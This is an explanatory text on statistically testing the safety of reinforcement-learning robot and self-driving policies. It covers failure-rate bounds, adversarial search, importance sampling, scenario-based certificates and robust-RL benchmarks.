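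Testing each change separately shows the developer what to fix, but it can miss failures that happen only when several changes occur together. Suppose a robot moving at 2 metres per second starts to brake when it measures an edge 0.8 metres away. With normal brakes, it needs 0.5 metres to stop.

| Condition | Distance used |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 m |
| Commands arrive 0.1 seconds late | 0.70 m |
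| Brakes have three quarters of their normal strength | 0.67 m |
| Sensor overestimates the distance by 0.1 metres | 0.60 m |
| All three | 0.97 m |

The robot survives each problem alone with at least ten centimetres to spare, but with all three it goes over the edge.

### What a run of successes can show

If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

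p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For n trials, where n is more than about 20, the bound is close to 3/n. Ten successful runs of a real robot are compatible with falls in about one run in four. To support a limit of one failure in 1,000 runs, a developer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

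The length of a run also matters. A hundred runs of 20 seconds add up to 33 minutes. If the chance of a fall is the same in every second, a system that never falls in that time could still average more than five falls per hour.

Small samples are even less useful for comparing two policies. Suppose one policy falls twice in 20 runs and another does not fall in 20. If the policies were equally safe, both falls would still come from the same policy about half the time.

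The bound assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions of use. Twenty runs on the same dry floor do not measure the failure rate on a wet one. The trials must also all test the same policy. If five policies are trained separately and run 20 times each, pooling the 100 runs can hide a bad policy. When four of the policies never fall and the fifth falls in half its runs, the average failure rate is 10%, although none of the five fails at that rate. The developer needs many trials of the policy that will go into use, and several training seeds to judge the training method. If five seeds all produce good policies, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next seed produces a bad one is 45%.

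### Searching for harmful disturbances

Random tests can miss a weakness that a search finds quickly. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, by Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), shows this on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. The planner is rule-based, not trained by reinforcement learning, but the search methods treat it as a black box, so they would work the same way on a neural network. In the simulated test, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

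In 2,000 runs with random noise, the truck never collided, which gives an upper bound of about 0.15%. Warner and colleagues then tried two kinds of search:

- *Adaptive stress testing* trains a second agent by reinforcement learning to choose the noise. The agent earns more for probable noise and loses reward if the run ends without a collision, especially if the vehicles stayed far apart.
- *Diffusion-based failure sampling* generates many noise sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative network on those and repeats.

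After 1,000 training runs for each method, stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 new runs, and diffusion sampling caused nine collisions in 300. Neither figure estimates how often the truck would crash in use, because both methods deliberately select harmful noise. Stress testing also tended to find the same pattern of failure repeatedly, using far less probable noise than diffusion sampling. A developer can start with stress testing to check whether any weakness exists, but should use a more varied search before deciding what to repair.

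We may learn nothing about the planner from some of these collisions. Warner and colleagues classify four of the nine as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared to prevent them. But the required braking passed that limit on average only 0.23 seconds before impact, so a planner that reacted earlier might have prevented some of them. *SaFeR* (2026), a paper on generating driving tests, reports that most of the collisions from one competing generator were unavoidable in theory, and treats such cases as invalid tests. Unavoidable collisions are useless for comparing policies, but any that can happen on the road still belong in an estimate of how often people would be hurt.

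A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, so the developer should record how many runs each search used.

### Estimating the rate of rare failures

After finding a weakness, the developer still has to estimate how often it will cause failures, which is slow with ordinary simulation when failures are rare. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated four-legged robot, trained with PPO, that failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, or once every 2,800 runs on average. Estimating that rate to within about 10% takes about 100 failures, and therefore about 280,000 runs. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, describe ordinary simulation as inefficient for probabilities of around one in 1,000 or less.

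Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for this in the estimate. Suppose a strong gust occurs in one run out of 10,000, and the robot falls in 30% of the runs with a gust. Ordinary testing would take about 33,000 runs to produce one fall. If the developer adds a gust to half of the simulated runs, 1,000 runs produce about 150 falls. Each fall gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 150 × 0.0002/1,000, or 3 in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

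In general, the estimate is

(1/N) · Σ w(τ) · 1[τ is a failure], with w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ)

where τ is a run, p is its probability in use and q its probability in the test. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, by Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), applies this to disturbances at every time step. The weight of a run is then the product of the ratios at all its steps. Such products can become very uneven. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 steps multiplies to more than 17,000, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

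The method requires the probability of each disturbance when the system is in use. If gusts actually occur in one run out of 1,000, the estimate in the example is ten times too low, and running more simulations does not correct it. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) points out that realistic tests of autonomous systems rarely have a model of these probabilities.

The test must also cover every way the system can fail. Delecki and colleagues illustrate this with a pendulum that falls to the left or right about twice in 100,000 runs. An older method learned to push it in only one direction. Over ten repetitions, its estimates of how often the pendulum falls were 54% too low on average and varied by only about five percentage points, so close agreement between repetitions does not show that an estimate is right.

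Their own method chooses disturbances according to the current state, and it found both directions. With 50,000 runs per estimate, its average error was 6% to 18% on four systems, including a car at a crossing and an aircraft that had to avoid the ground. Ordinary simulation with the same number of runs had errors of 28% to 81%. Checking these results took ten million ordinary runs per system, and few developers of a complex robot could run that many.

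*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes how subset simulation splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a robot may come within 60 centimetres of an edge in 10% of runs, within 40 centimetres in 10% of those, within 20 centimetres in 10% of those, and go over in 10% of those. Its chance of falling is then 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Too few runs at any stage can make the result badly wrong. The chain also has to lead towards the failure, so this one would miss a robot that falls because a motor stops in the middle of the platform.

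Weighting helps less with real robots, where runs are few. He and colleagues used it in 50 trials of a robot arm that had to pick up a banana and put it down. Because the weights were uneven, the trials gave about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. Twelve ordinary trials without a failure would leave an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate, so estimates such as the 3.7% for their best version are very uncertain.

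### What a statistical certificate assumes

A certificate is a guarantee attached to a test result. The strictest kind proves from the equations of motion that no run can fail, but this requires a correct model and quickly becomes too complex. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such proofs remain limited for real systems and instead develops guarantees for importance sampling estimates.

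*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) certifies a policy from sampled runs and then uses the certificate to choose new training situations.

1. Train a policy with PPO.
2. Run it 1,000 times and label each run as safe or unsafe.
3. Compress the observed states into a short description with a neural network, and fit two boundaries around the states that appear safe, one strict and one lenient.
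4. Calculate a lower and an upper bound on the chance of breaking the safety rule.
5. Find starting states that lead to the region between the two boundaries, where safety is unclear. Train further from those, then run the policy again and calculate new bounds.

They tested the method on two simulated tasks, with a confidence level of 99.9%.

| Task | First bounds | After targeted training | After more ordinary PPO |
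|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11–41% | 9–18% | 20–45% |
| CartPole | 21–48% | 10–15% | 21–43% |

The targeted training lowered the upper bound on the failure rate and narrowed the gap between the bounds much more than the same amount of ordinary training did. The narrower gap makes the failure rate better known but does not make it acceptable, and the final bounds still allow a violation in about one run out of six.

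The guarantee rests on a theorem from the scenario approach, a method for drawing conclusions from sampled constraints. If a developer fits d parameters to N runs and sets aside k runs that break the rule, the violation rate is at most ε, except with probability δ, when

C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ

Here i runs from 0 to k + d − 1, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. With one parameter and no violations, the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, which is the rule for trials without a failure. Each additional parameter raises the bound, because a boundary fitted to the test runs will match them better than new ones.

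Prashant and Easwaran calculate their bounds with a shorter formula, which can give lower values than the theorem supports. With one parameter and no violations, it gives a bound of zero even after one run. With 1,000 runs, 11 parameters and 50 violations, it gives 8.9%, while the theorem gives about 13.5%. The published bounds may therefore be too optimistic. Developers who use the approach should solve the theorem's inequality numerically instead.

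The certificate is also valid only if every starting state is safe and the sampled runs have the same distribution as runs in use. A new floor, load or camera changes the distribution in use, so the certificate no longer applies, whatever its confidence level.

### How robust methods compare under the same tests

A developer also has to choose which training methods to try. Papers usually test a new method on the disturbances it was built for, which makes methods hard to compare. *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark by Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), tests many methods under the same conditions. It contains 17 robust algorithms, two of which also limit cost, and six standard ones. The tests cover 273 settings: 220 in a broad comparison, 44 that isolate one source of disturbance and nine more that include combined changes.

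In the standard control tasks, Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds, usually on the undisturbed task, although some methods add their own disturbances during training. They then froze the policy and ran it for 20 episodes in each condition. They scaled the scores so that 0 typically represents a random policy and 100 an expert or another strong reference. The broad comparison included 14 robust and six standard algorithms.

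The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher on average under the mildest changes, but only 5.1 points higher under the strongest. Both groups got worse as the changes grew. On the walking tasks, the mildest level changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the strongest by 40%. One version of domain randomisation was trained on changes of up to 10%, which covered only the mildest level. The robust methods therefore help most near the conditions they were prepared for and give limited protection against much larger changes.

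The average advantage also overstates how much robust training contributes, because some robust methods build on stronger ordinary algorithms. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each robust method with its base algorithm where they had a match.

| Type of robust method | Gain over the standard group | Gain over its own base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 |
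| Online, changes the training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Offline, changes the data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, generates possible futures | 9.8 | 2.5 |

Online methods, unlike offline ones, collect new experience during training. For the last two types, the 95% interval for the gain over the base algorithm includes zero. The second column covers only one to three methods per type, and some of the online methods trained for longer than their base algorithm. Tests of a robust method on a new robot should include its base algorithm, given the same amount of training.

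The disturbance a method is designed for does not reliably predict where it does best. In tests of single disturbances, mostly on the one-legged Hopper, domain randomisation with the SAC algorithm did best under changed dynamics, as intended, but also under delayed execution. ATLA with memory and a smoothness penalty, which trains against false observations, did best under observation and action errors. The best offline method varied with the disturbance. A developer therefore should not rule out a method only because its paper addresses another kind of uncertainty.

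These scores measure reward, so they do not show how many of the lost points came from falls.

### Delays and combined changes

Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online method and the strongest offline method from their comparison under several changes at once. For the Hopper, they varied friction, mass and motor strength, pushed the body, added noise to the commands and delayed them by one or two steps of 8 milliseconds. For a robot arm that pushes an object, they changed the dynamics, sensor readings and time between actions, and moved the goal by 25 centimetres. Both methods fell below half their normal scores on both tasks.

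Changed dynamics did the most damage on each task, but the second most harmful change differed between tasks. For the Hopper it was delay, which reduced the score by about two thirds, because a late action can make a balancing robot fall. For the arm it was the moved goal, which reduced the score by about a quarter. The arm test was extreme, with link masses from 0.03 to 32 times normal, so it shows that the methods have limits but not that they would fail under a realistic combination.

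A separate test with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid confirms that high reward does not guarantee that the robot will stay up when its commands are delayed. The two policies with the highest rewards stayed up for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes when their commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

The difference between performance and safety was even clearer when a Franka robot arm had to open a drawer. Chen and colleagues tested each policy under 14 conditions outside its training range, such as a heavier cabinet or a longer delay. PPO with domain randomisation performed at 99.6%, and so did SPiDR, which also penalises disagreement between simulators. Recording only whether the drawer opened would therefore not have distinguished them, but SPiDR kept its joint-limit cost within the budget in 84% of episodes, compared with 0% for PPO with domain randomisation.

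The comparison does not isolate the effect of SPiDR's disagreement penalty, because plain domain randomisation was trained without a cost limit and so nothing discouraged it from pushing the joints too far. A fairer test of the penalty would compare SPiDR with domain randomisation under the same cost limit. The drawer and humanoid results also come from three training seeds, with 128 episodes per condition.

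For one task, the benchmark compares its simulated changes with measurements from a real robot, which used a vision-language-action model to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The robot's logs showed an execution delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians. Both were at the second of four test levels, so the simulation covered milder and more severe cases. A developer can set the test range for any robot by measuring its usual delay and noise and testing well beyond them.

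In the same test, the size of a disturbance was a poor guide to its effect. The strongest blur changed the camera image by only 13% but reduced performance to a third of normal. Changing the brightness altered the image about seven times as much and had almost no effect on performance. Under the strongest change in gravity, the model kept 95% of its performance. The test measured how closely the arm followed a recorded demonstration, so the results do not show how often it would have inserted the battery.

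### Training with the disturbance or meeting it afterwards

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) earlier built *Robust Gymnasium*, which offers more than 60 tasks, including some with safety limits and some with several cooperating agents. It can disturb observations, rewards, actions and the environment, at random or through an adversary, and can combine these disturbances. It has more tasks than RobustRLlib but fewer robust algorithms, and its published tests do not cover delay.

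The two benchmarks also mostly measure different things. Many of the tests by Gu and colleagues apply the disturbance during both training and testing, which measures whether an algorithm can learn in difficult conditions. Most of the RobustRLlib tests apply it only to a finished policy, which measures how well the policy handles a disturbance it may not have encountered before. A good result in the first kind of test does not imply a good result in the second. When Gu and colleagues tried both on a running robot trained with PPO, noise in the observations or actions lowered its performance faster if the noise had been absent from training.

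In another experiment, they gave a large language model a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and used it to choose false observations for a four-legged robot. These lowered the robot's reward more than random noise from the same range did. The experiment does not show that a language model finds the most harmful false observations.

### What simulated tests leave out

A benchmark cannot measure a robot's failure rate in use, because the benchmark's test conditions do not occur in the same proportions as real ones. A score that gives equal weight to mild and severe gravity changes does not measure how often a robot will fail if it always works under normal gravity but often crosses wet floors. To turn simulated results into a failure rate, the developer needs data on how often each condition occurs where the robot will work.

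Simulated tests also can't reveal problems caused by things the simulator leaves out, such as loose tiles, or the vision errors that the racing drone MonoRace's simulator didn't include. People are hard to simulate too, since they may change their behaviour once they get used to a robot.

Real trials are therefore necessary even after good simulated results, and they should start where a failure does little harm, for example at low speed, on a safety line and with a person ready to stop the robot. If that person steps in, the run should count as a failure unless the recording clearly shows that the robot would have recovered. Otherwise the most dangerous runs would be left out of the failure count. He et al. ran their robot arm in a fixed workspace away from people, and they state that their results do not certify it for uncontrolled places or places with people.

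The developer should also record the delay, load, sensor noise and floor type in every real run and compare them with the ranges tested. If the delay reaches 120 milliseconds in use but the longest delay tested was 80 milliseconds, the measured failure rate no longer applies. The robot should then slow down or stop until the developer has tested it at the longer delay.
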